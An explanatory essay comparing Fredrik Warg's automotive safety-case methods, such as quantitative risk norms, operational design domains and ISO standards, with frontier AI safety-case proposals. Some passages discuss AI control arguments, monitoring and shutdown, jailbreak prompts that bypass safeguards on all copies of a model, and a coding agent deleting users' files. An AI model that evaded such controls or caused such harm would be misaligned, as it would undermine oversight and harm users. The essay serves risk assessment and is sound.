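# Fredrik Warg's automotive safety case methods and the assurance of frontier AI

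## Safety cases for cars and for frontier AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to put the system into service, and a reviewer then checks it for flaws. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the practice has since spread to aviation, defence, healthcare and self-driving cars. Since 2024, researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

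Fredrik Warg, a researcher at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, works on safety cases for automated vehicles, including those with machine-learning components. His work is relevant to the frontier AI proposals because car engineers already face two of the same difficulties: they cannot verify a trained model by reading it, and the vehicle acts without a person approving each step.

### Claim, argument and evidence

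For example, an electric car has to estimate how much charge remains in its battery. A badly wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to thermal runaway, in which the battery keeps heating itself. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies an estimator built on a machine-learning model. The design pairs the model with a simpler, non-AI monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the model's output.

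A safety case for this design could start with the claim that a wrong estimate will not send the battery into thermal runaway. The argument would be that the monitor blocks any unsafe output, whatever went wrong inside the model, and is simple enough for engineers to build and check to a high standard. The evidence would be test results, including those from fault-injection tests, in which engineers deliberately feed the system false signals and record how it responds.

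Test results alone would not show that the battery is safe. The argument connects them to thermal runaway, and writing it down makes explicit the assumption that the monitor can step in however the model fails. Skoglund and colleagues warn that where it cannot, some of the safety requirements apply to the model itself. For example, a check on the permitted range may never catch an estimate that sticks at a plausible value. The developer then needs evidence about the model, such as evidence that its training data were representative and still match conditions on the road. The study's fault-injection experiments served this purpose by disturbing the model's sensor inputs to learn how it fails. The team worried most about estimates that were too low.

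A full safety case repeats this pattern over many levels. *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems* (Warg and Skoglund, 2019) follows the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2, in which a top-level claim rests on sub-claims, evidence or assumptions. Each sub-claim needs support in the same way, until every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. Each argument also needs a justification of why the material beneath a claim is enough to support it. Engineers often draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where claims are "goals", arguments are "strategies" and evidence is "solutions".

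The same structure works for qualities other than safety, and is then called an assurance case. Warg and Skoglund give an example of why a developer may need this broader kind. A car may switch to automated driving only on roads certified for it, because nobody has defined how the system behaves elsewhere. The car determines its position from satellite signals, so an attacker who fakes its position could get it to use automated driving on an uncertified road. The safety goal therefore depends on a security goal, protection against spoofing, so a safety argument that ignores security is incomplete.

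### Warg's research and standards work

Warg is a senior researcher and research lead in RISE's Dependable Transport Systems unit, and received a doctorate in computer engineering from Chalmers University of Technology in 2006. RISE's profile page *Fredrik Warg* mentions more than 15 national and European research projects, two of which Warg led, and work as a functional safety assessor. The large ESPLANADE project ran from January 2017 to March 2020 with eleven partners, including Volvo Cars and the suppliers Veoneer and Aptiv. Warg's (2020) final report, *ESPLANADE*, counts 18 scientific papers. The successor project ran from 2021 to 2023, and SAFER's page *SALIENCE4CAV* names Warg as its project manager. It dealt with software updates, which are difficult to release frequently because the safety argument has to be complete and consistent for every version. An older RISE profile also lists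 Warg's contributions to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the document that ISO (2025) has since published as ISO/TS 5083, a guide to the safety of automated driving systems.

Nearly all of the research is joint. Warg is first author of the 2019 paper on argument patterns, with Martin Skoglund, and of *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases* (2019), with Hans Blom, Jonas Borg and Rolf Johansson. Warg also led *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020), with Johansson, Skoglund, Anders Thorsén, Mattias Brännström, Magnus Gyllenhammar and Martin Sanfridson. Skoglund is first author of the battery study, with Warg, Aria Mirzai, Thorsén, Karl Lundgren, Peter Folkesson and Bastian Havers-Zulka as co-authors. Warg also co-wrote *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), on describing a vehicle's permitted operating conditions in a form software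 can read.

### Three standards for three sources of harm

Car engineers draw on three documents from ISO, the international standards body, when they build these arguments. Each document covers harm from a different kind of cause.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a programming mistake that stops the brakes from responding (ISO, 2018).

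ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm caused by limited performance or poor specification when nothing has broken. For example, a camera might work exactly as built but miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO (2022) intends the standard for functions that rely on complex sensors and processing to read their surroundings. It covers foreseeable misuse but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

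ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, chiefly those that use machine learning. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in those components (ISO, 2024).

A function may need more than one of these standards. For the battery estimator, Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO/PAS 8800 to the machine-learning model and ISO 26262 to the monitor and the function as a whole. They left out ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors, but a self-driving car with cameras and lidar would also need it. The standards are also still changing. ISO had a working draft of the third edition of ISO 26262 in March 2026 and began studying a new draft of ISO 21448 that July.

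A standard can weaken the safety argument it is meant to support. Carmakers usually demonstrate safety by meeting every requirement of ISO 26262 and collecting the resulting documents into a safety case. Warg and Skoglund describe the implicit argument as being that conformance itself proves safety. They would prefer developers to explain why the particular product is safe, and they think this matters more as systems become more complex. A comparison with frontier AI should therefore not assume that every automotive safety case contains the careful, explicit argument that textbooks describe.

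### What changes without a driver

Under ISO 26262, the work begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list the malfunctions that could cause harm and the driving situations in which each would matter. They rate each combination by how severe an accident could be, how often vehicles are exposed to the situation, and how well the people involved could still avoid the accident. They use these ratings to derive safety goals, which are the top-level safety requirements for the whole vehicle. All later design and testing depends on these goals, so missing one is serious.

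Warg and colleagues argue that this procedure does not suit an automated driving system (ADS), a system that does all of the driving for an extended period. Their main example is a fault that limits a car's deceleration to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. With a human driver this is a hazard, because the driver expects the car to stop faster. Engineers can estimate the risk from statistics on how often drivers need to brake significantly harder than 4 m/s².

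For an ADS, that frequency depends on the system under analysis. If the ADS correctly measures that its brakes are weakened, it can slow down and leave longer gaps. Its developers may also have instructed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² purely for comfort, and it will then drive so that it very rarely needs 4 m/s². How often the car meets a dangerous situation therefore depends on its own earlier decisions, including those made for reasons other than safety. An engineer who treats exposure as a fixed input to the HARA is assuming part of what the analysis was meant to establish, and Warg and colleagues warn of this circular reasoning.

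Unless the ADS works only under very narrow conditions, the number of situations it can meet is practically infinite, and no one can argue convincingly that a list of them is complete. Frequencies also vary with time and place. Snow is seasonal, and pedestrians cross some streets far more than others, so a single figure fixed during design may make a vehicle needlessly cautious when it could use local data. The public is also promised something different. With a brake system, the promise is a certain stopping power, while with an ADS it is something closer to a safe journey from A to B, and it covers other road users as well as passengers. A rule such as "never exceed the speed limit" captures only a small part of that promise.

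The paper makes clear that these are conceptual arguments with invented numbers. The braking example holds only if the ADS has an accurate measure of its own condition, but the point about exposure still seems sound. In response, the paper replaces the list of situations with a quantitative risk norm, a set of maximum frequencies for outcomes of each severity.

Removing the driver also creates a problem at handover. Warg writes in the ESPLANADE report that person and machine must always agree on which of them is responsible for the driving, and that the handover procedure must tolerate any reasonable human mistake. In the project's truck example, the ADS prompts the user to take over when the truck is about to leave the conditions the ADS was designed for (its operational design domain). If the user does not respond, the truck brakes to a stop in its lane.

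### The proposals of 2024

Two papers brought safety cases into the discussion of frontier AI. The earlier, *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, appeared in March 2024. It defines a safety case as a rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe if a developer deploys them in a particular setting. "Unlikely" means that the estimated probability of catastrophe over the deployment period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

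The procedure comes from older engineering methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a system can fail. The developer first describes everything it intends to deploy, including the software around the models and the staff who review flagged outputs. It then breaks "catastrophe" down into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the server, and justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting. Next, it divides the system into subsystems and assesses the risk from each one alone and from their interactions.

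Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could use into four types. An inability argument is that the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that measures such as monitoring or restricted internet access would prevent them from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the systems could cause great harm but will not, because they reliably behave as intended. A deference argument is that credible AI advisers judge the systems to be safe.

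The authors expect developers to move through these types in that order as models become more capable. Inability is the most familiar type. Testers think of ways to cause a catastrophe with the model, design simpler stand-in tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, and train the model on them. If the model still fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the plans. The list of plans is the weak step, because the testers are unlikely to think of everything, and the developer has to argue that they did about as well as real attackers would. Warg and colleagues found the same difficulty with driving situations, where the argument also depends on a list that no one can show to be complete.

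The other paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI in October 2024. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe enough" in the particular context where it will operate. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The paper sketches an example for a large language model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is unable to cause such an event, and the evidence consists of capability evaluations, expert consultation, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much prompting and software tools might improve the model. The paper does not present the sketch as sufficient even for near-term systems,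 and the sketch leaves open how such evidence could establish so low a probability.

Buhl and colleagues also distinguish safety cases from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. A framework is a policy for all of a company's frontier models, and typically names the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. A safety case concerns one system, and besides showing that the company followed its framework, it has to explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. Warg and Skoglund make a similar point when they object to treating conformance with ISO 26262 as proof of safety.

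The idea spread quickly. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024 and has built on Clymer's types of argument. Much of the appeal of safety cases comes from their record in other industries, among which Buhl and colleagues name autonomous vehicles. But Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective, and that critics see a risk of false assurance.

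Warg is not known to have taken part in this debate or commented on frontier AI. RISE lists safe AI among Warg's research interests, but none of the papers on the current RISE profile concerns frontier AI. Any comparison between the two fields therefore has to be based on the methods themselves. Feakins and colleagues argue that if none of the techniques from safety-critical industries carries over, the success of safety cases in those industries is no reason to use them for frontier AI. Both fields use the term "safety case", but it is still an open question whether they share the methods that make a safety case convincing.

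## Limits on harm set by calculation

The usual hazard analysis starts from situations on the road, which causes the problems that Warg and colleagues found in it. Their quantitative risk norm starts instead from the harm that people want to avoid.

### From outcomes to safety goals

The developer first sorts outcomes into consequence classes by severity and gives each class a maximum frequency per hour of operation. Warg and colleagues illustrate this with six classes. Three cover injuries, up to death, and three cover lesser events, such as dented bodywork or careless driving that forces others into an emergency manoeuvre. The limits apply throughout the operational design domain.

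Engineers can't design a car to avoid "moderate injury" directly, so the developer next defines incident types, such as a collision with a pedestrian below 10 km/h. Every conceivable incident must belong to exactly one type. The developer can guarantee this, for example, by dividing all collisions according to what the car hits and how fast. The paper acknowledges that crashes the car provokes between other road users are harder to define clearly.

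An incident type is useful only if engineers can estimate how often it leads to each class of harm and can design the car to act on it. A boundary between types at 10 km/h may make sense if severe injuries become much more likely above that speed. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would not be useful, because the car's sensors could not recognise them.

Each incident type gets a frequency budget and becomes one safety goal: keep this kind of incident below this frequency. The budgets have to satisfy one rule. For every consequence class, the contributions from all incident types must add up to less than the limit for that class:

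Σₖ f(j,k) < L(j) for every class j

Here f(j,k) is how often incident type k leads to consequence j, and L(j) is the limit.

In an example with invented figures, the norm allows 10 light injuries, 3 moderate injuries and 1 death per ten million hours of driving (10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷ per hour). There are only two incident types. Collisions with pedestrians below 10 km/h have a budget of 8 per ten million hours, and 70% of them cause light injury and 30% moderate injury. Faster collisions have a budget of 2, and 20% of them cause light injury, 50% moderate injury and 30% death.

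| Per ten million hours | Limit | From slow collisions | From faster collisions | Total | Total with slow budget cut to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 10 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Moderate injury | 3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | **3.4** | 2.8 |
| Death | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Moderate injuries exceed their limit, while the other classes are below theirs. Cutting the budget for slow collisions from 8 to 6 fixes this. The developer could instead cut the budget for faster collisions from 2 to just under 1.2, which would also reduce deaths. Either cut makes one safety goal harder to meet, so the choice depends partly on what engineers can build.

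Whether a design meets the limits depends on the injury percentages as well as the budgets. If slow collisions caused moderate injury in 40% of cases instead of 30%, the corrected design would exceed the limit again. Warg and colleagues expect developers to take these percentages from research and national accident databases, which hold extensive data on traffic injuries.

### The cost of proof

Setting a limit is much easier than showing that a car meets it. Suppose a fleet drives T hours without a death. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of this is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below one death per ten million hours, T must be large enough that this probability is at most 5% when λ equals the limit. This takes about 3/λ, or 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need about eight years, and a single death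 would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

ISO 21448 uses the same statistical model in an example for emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, report that test-driving targets derived this way become infeasible at higher levels of automation. They reviewed methods for reducing test driving and found none that could fully replace it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that a company's mileage may be spread over several software versions, and that an update can change the rate the company is trying to measure.

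A developer therefore has to calculate part of the answer from the reliability of components. Warg and colleagues argue that numerical limits help here, because a single budget can cover every cause of an incident, whether a programming error, a broken part or a sensor that detects objects poorly. The budget can also account for redundancy. For example, if two sensing systems each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But low sun could blind two cameras at once, so the developer needs evidence that the failures are independent.

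### From the norm to a safe speed

Later work uses the norm to decide how a car should drive. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) bases a norm for pedestrian collisions on Swedish injury data and an estimate of total hours driven. The norm requires an average of at least 100,000 hours between impacts below 10 km/h, rising tenfold with each further 10 km/h to a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h.

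They combine these limits with assumptions about how often a pedestrian appears on the road. On an urban road at 50 km/h, they assume one encounter every 1,000 hours. Impacts at 30 to 40 km/h are allowed at most once in 100 million hours, so at most one encounter in 100,000 can be allowed to end in such an impact. On a highway at the same speed, they assume one encounter in a million hours, so the limit rises to one encounter in 100.

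Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, whose method Krook and colleagues summarise, use the calculation to set a speed limit. They simulate how well a collision-avoidance system brakes from different starting speeds. If impacts of a given severity would happen too often on a road, the car has to drive more slowly there. This avoids the circular reasoning in the older hazard analysis, because the car's speed is now a result of the calculation. That speed still depends on the assumed number of pedestrians, and if that number is ten times too low, the car will be allowed to fail ten times too often.

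For part of their argument, Krook and colleagues show how to prove mathematically that a model of the car never hits a pedestrian as long as its sensing, planning and braking components meet stated requirements. They then limit how often each requirement may fail, so that the total stays within the norm. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends the speed calculation to more general driving decisions. It simulates a jaywalking pedestrian in front of the car and another vehicle close behind, so braking for the pedestrian can cause a collision with the vehicle. Gyllenhammar co-authored the 2020 risk norm, but Warg was not involved in this study.

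Numerical limits can be used together with lists of situations. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates hourly rates for individual scenarios. In one example, a hazardous encounter with a falling tree on a German highway is estimated to occur 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, which is low enough that the method requires no safety measure. A partly blocked lane would lead to an unacceptable 2 × 10⁻³ harmful events per hour if the car never reacted, so the method derives a safety requirement for it. Engineers may find such scenarios easier to work with than a general goal about collisions, but they again have to show that they have not missed any.

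### Who decides what is acceptable

Warg and colleagues do not specify the limits. They expect society and customers to set a political upper limit on harm, and they want the norm to be consistent with the state of the art. They recognise that explicit limits may seem controversial, since a norm in effect permits a certain number of deaths per hour of operation. They answer that existing standards also accept some deaths, though implicitly.

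Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, likewise find that ISO 26262 never states the level of risk behind its requirements. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define the acceptance criteria, although Salem and colleagues regard these criteria as a matter for societal negotiation.

ISO 21448 lists several principles that a manufacturer could use. A positive risk balance means that the car causes less harm than human drivers would. Another principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a third compares its risk with people's natural risk of death. The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle also takes the cost of safety measures into account. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that industries using ALARP usually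 set two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the limits are a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million. The risk norm has only a ceiling for each class, so it gives a developer who has met the ceiling no reason to improve further. A regulator could add an ALARP duty below the ceiling.

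Harm can also be unfairly distributed even when the total is low. Warg and colleagues say a norm would hardly be acceptable if all the deaths it permitted were of children, even if the total were far below that for human drivers. Koopman and Widen make this objection to any target for net fatalities. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They consider a net reduction in harm necessary but not sufficient, and would also require developers to protect vulnerable groups and avoid negligent driving.

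The risk norm only partly meets this objection. It separates injuries from deaths, and a developer can give collisions with children their own incident type. But the summation rule limits only the total for each severity, so it doesn't prevent an unfair allocation. Separate limits for vulnerable groups would address the school-bus example, but the stop-sign example needs a rule about conduct.

### Writing a norm for frontier AI

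A norm for a frontier AI model could have the same layout. Its consequence classes might range from small financial losses to mass death. One boundary could come from laws in California and New York, which define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The limits could apply per year of deployment. The incident types might be cyberattacks, biological attacks, harmful actions the model takes on its own, and "anything else".

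This list is complete by definition, but "anything else" is not a useful incident type, because no one can estimate how often such incidents would lead to mass death or design a model to prevent them. The leftover category can be small for a car, which can hit only so many things, but for a general-purpose model it could contain much of the risk. Many of the other incidents would also involve people acting on the model's output, so they are more like crashes a car provokes between other road users than its own collisions.

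The next difficulty is the lack of base rates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI. Its method therefore relies on experts to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The experts first estimate the risk without AI, then how it changes as models score better on benchmarks. A simulation combines these estimates and their uncertainty into a range for yearly damage.

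Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, and language models playing the role of experts gave estimates for all nine. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. But the human experts became less certain as the assumed AI capabilities rose, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

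Even the starting point is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Cybercrime is the easier case to estimate because attacks happen all the time. When they tried to derive a limit for biological risk, they found too little evidence to support any number.

Severity is a separate problem that better data would not solve. A car crash can kill only the people in and around the vehicles, so "death" works as the top class of a road norm. The worst outcome from frontier AI has no such bound. If the top class is "at least 1,000 deaths", an event that kills 1,000 people counts the same as one that kills a billion. The developer could add more classes, but to keep expected deaths constant across them, the permitted frequency must fall tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. A limit of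 one in ten million per year for 1,000 deaths would become one in ten trillion for a billion deaths.

Other industries offer little guidance on what limit to start from. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Buhl and colleagues use a limit within this range, one in ten million, in their sketch. But showing from experience alone that this limit is met, with the same statistics as for cars, would take 30 million years of deployment without such an event.

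Adversaries make the frequencies unstable. Attackers look for weaknesses in a model and share what they find, whereas pedestrians do not look for the conditions in which a car's sensors fail. The statistical model for test driving assumes a constant rate, but an attacker who learns a new technique can change the rate suddenly. Defenders also adapt, which the nine cyber models leave out. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

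A developer has some control over exposure, much as an automated car does when it slows down. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through the company's own servers counts as 1, restricted access is lower, and publishing the model's weights can be higher, because users can then remove the safeguards. The researchers chose these values as illustrative assumptions, and describe the evidence on this part of the calculation as the weakest.

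All copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a prompt that gets past the safeguards of one copy will probably work on the others. A million hours of ordinary use therefore provide little evidence about a prompt that nobody has tried. Vehicle fleets have a similar problem. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update, or a power cut that disables traffic lights, could affect hundreds of cars at once, which would invalidate forecasts that treat crashes as independent. The harm from each crash is still limited, so the total grows with the number of crashes, and the operator can stop the fleet. By contrast, copies of an AI model can all contribute to the same event, such as a coordinated cyberattack, and a limit on what each copy does separately would not capture the severity of that event.

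These obstacles are less serious for frequent, minor harms. For example, a company could count how often its coding agent deletes a user's files and set a limit on that rate. Warg's norm also has classes for incidents without injury. But a good record on minor incidents would not show that catastrophes are rare, because catastrophes may have different causes.

### Capability thresholds and numerical limits

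AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do and which precautions must then follow. For example, OpenAI's framework has a threshold for models that can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Such a threshold doesn't specify how often harm may occur. Two models with the same abilities can pose very different risks, depending on who has access to them and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

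The wording can also be vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises terms such as "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to someone building a biological weapon, because they have no numerical definition that a regulator could enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is far looser than the rule in American aviation, where failures that prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. The two figures cover different things, but the gap between them shows that a regulator would still have to decide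 how strict the limits should be.

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, uses that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those thresholds when it makes decisions. They argue that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to determine those decisions, and that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits on risk. For now, it seems better to use risk estimates to help set thresholds than to base decisions on them directly, because a rough estimate can reveal that a threshold is badly placed even when it can't show that a model is safe.

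The calculation also has to specify the baseline against which it measures AI's risk. For risks that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model increases them. But the increase will look smaller if the baseline includes competitors' models. Each company could then justify a dangerous release by citing the others' models. A road norm avoids this problem because it limits the car's total contribution to harm.

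Limits for automated AI research may not need a frequency. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the rate of AI progress and setting the threshold at a clear break from the earlier trend. Such a break is easier to observe than a probability of catastrophe, but it only indicates that risk may be rising and does not establish how much harm is acceptable.

### Confidence in the number

A safety case may give a probability, such as a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe, but reviewers also have to decide how confident they are in the argument behind it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a forecast of sunshine, where confidence might come from a record showing that the forecaster's predictions of sunshine are right 95% of the time.

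The researchers tested two ways of calculating confidence on a small part of a safety case for cyber misuse. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five more and shutting the model down within another. For illustration, the researchers assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the evidence for these steps, and further probabilities to the assumptions connecting the evidence to the claim. Multiplying all the probabilities gave a confidence of 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero.

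To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, each of its seven parts would need about 99.3%, and a full safety case has many more parts. Adding a relevant claim that is at all doubtful lowers the result, so a more thorough case can look worse. Both methods treat every part as necessary, and multiplying the confidences is valid only if the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that separate arguments for the same claim might do better. But those arguments would help only if they did not share a mistake.

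Doubt about a safety argument can matter far more than the probability it gives. Suppose a developer claims a yearly probability of catastrophe of one in ten million, and reviewers are 95% confident in the reasoning. If the probability is one in 1,000 when the reasoning is wrong, the overall probability is about one in 20,000, or 500 times the claimed figure. These numbers are invented. The same calculation applies to cars, but car developers can at least compare their estimates with accident records and correct them as the fleet drives.

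A narrower claim makes the task more manageable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent at a fictional company, RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Because the claim covers one agent at one company for a fixed period, reviewers can examine what the agent has access to and what damage it could do there. Showing this by observation alone would still take about 30,000 independent three-month trials without harm. The case concludes only that the company could argue that the agent is safe to deploy once it has put the planned controls in place and collected the evidence.

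## Tests within stated operating limits

Like the RobotCorp case, a car's safety case makes a limited claim. Developers set its limits with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. These can include places, weather, times of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. If the ODD is dry motorways in daylight, the developer needs no evidence about snow or school crossings.

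### Staying inside the ODD

In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020), Gyllenhammar, Johansson, Warg and colleagues use the operational design domain (ODD) to limit both the safety case and the testing behind it. This works only if the vehicle never leaves its ODD while the system is driving, so the safety case has to show that too. They give four strategies for this, which Warg summarises in the ESPLANADE report.

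The developer can build a limit into the function. If the software never drives faster than 60 km/h, the car doesn't need to check that condition separately on the road. Other conditions can be checked once, before the car accepts control, such as whether the forecast is free of snow for the whole trip. The developer can also fix a condition in advance, for example by approving only certain roads. The car's sensors have to measure anything that can change without warning during the drive, such as fog.

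A developer who relies on a built-in speed limit needs evidence about a small piece of software. If the car must measure fog, the developer needs evidence that its sensors recognise fog reliably and that the car can respond in time, perhaps by entering a minimal risk condition such as standing still. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (2021), Gyllenhammar, Brännström, Warg and colleagues argue that a car needs a hierarchy of such conditions because its systems can degrade in different ways. A car with failing brakes, for instance, may not be able to stop where a car with a blocked camera could.

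Engineers usually describe an ODD in ordinary language, which test software can't check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* describes one in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. In its example, the template allows speed limits up to 30, with no unit given. If an engineer enters 31, the program reports the broken rule and does not produce the ODD. This catches mistakes in the description before anyone bases tests on it. The paper leaves checks during driving, such as whether the car is exceeding the limit, to future work.

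The paper also distinguishes a restrictive ODD, which contains only the conditions that engineers have listed, from a permissive one, which contains everything they have not excluded. It uses the restrictive kind, so its safety claim leaves out any condition nobody has thought of. A permissive ODD would include those conditions.

### Harm without a fault

A car can stay within its ODD, with nothing broken, and still hit someone. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that turns a design weakness into hazardous behaviour. In the earlier example of a camera that misses a pedestrian, the triggering condition is the low sun.

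*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the procedure in ISO 21448. Engineers identify the risks and look for the triggering conditions behind any unacceptable ones. If the system's response to a condition is not good enough, they change the function or its requirements. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They add each new scenario to the known list and estimate how likely the car is to meet one they have not found. If that risk is too high, they change the function again.

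In 2020, Warg and colleagues argued that an automated driving system (ADS) doesn't need a separate analysis of this kind. An automatic emergency brake can cause harm even when it meets its specification. If a pedestrian is in front and a heavy truck is close behind, no obvious braking rule avoids both collisions. An ADS, however, is specified to drive safely, so they say it "can be defined as safe". Any unsafe behaviour then violates the specification, so one hazard analysis and one risk budget can cover both faults and performance limits.

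The difficulty with this approach is defining "safely", which has a precise meaning only once someone has set the limits in the risk norm. The approach also leaves open how to collect evidence about each component. The 2025 battery study by Skoglund and colleagues, including Warg, divides that work between separate standards. The two approaches are compatible if the budget applies to the whole vehicle and the standards guide the work on its parts. The 2020 paper accepts evidence gathered under ISO 26262 but warns that using several standards can lead to inconsistencies, so the developer still has to show that the remaining risks add up to an acceptable total.

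### The battery experiment

In the battery study, Skoglund and colleagues injected faults into the inputs of a neural network that other researchers had trained to estimate charge from the previous 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. Each reading is stored as a 64-bit number. In each run, they forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle, and compared the estimates with those from undamaged data. They tested bits 3 to 64 but not the first two, because changing those could crash the program instead of altering the estimate.

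Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The bits that set a number's order of magnitude mattered most. Some faults had an effect only during part of the cycle. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, for example, large errors appeared only below about 44% charge, so a test that stopped at half charge would have missed them.

The size of an input error was a poor guide to the error in the estimate. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than they distorted the other inputs, but the estimates changed least when the fault was in the temperature data. The team suggests that the network gives its inputs different weights, which engineers can't see by looking at the data. This is a good reason to test the network itself.

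The experiment has a narrow scope. The network's training data covered only six mixed discharge cycles, and the team tested only one of several ways a sensor can fail. Neither of the team's error measures shows whether an estimate is too high or too low, though low estimates are more worrying.

Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor in their design, a simple non-AI component called a safety cage, needs to detect such faults. They leave testing the cage to future work, which could examine whether the cage and the network can fail together. The cage would read voltage and temperature, and in the general design it receives the same input signals as the network. If they share a faulty voltage sensor, the fault that misleads the network most could also mislead the cage.

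### Recognising unfamiliar input

A network may also fail because its input differs from anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such input, so that the car can reject the network's output or drive more cautiously. Warg co-wrote a paper on using this detection in safety work, *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (2023), with Jens Henriksson as first author.

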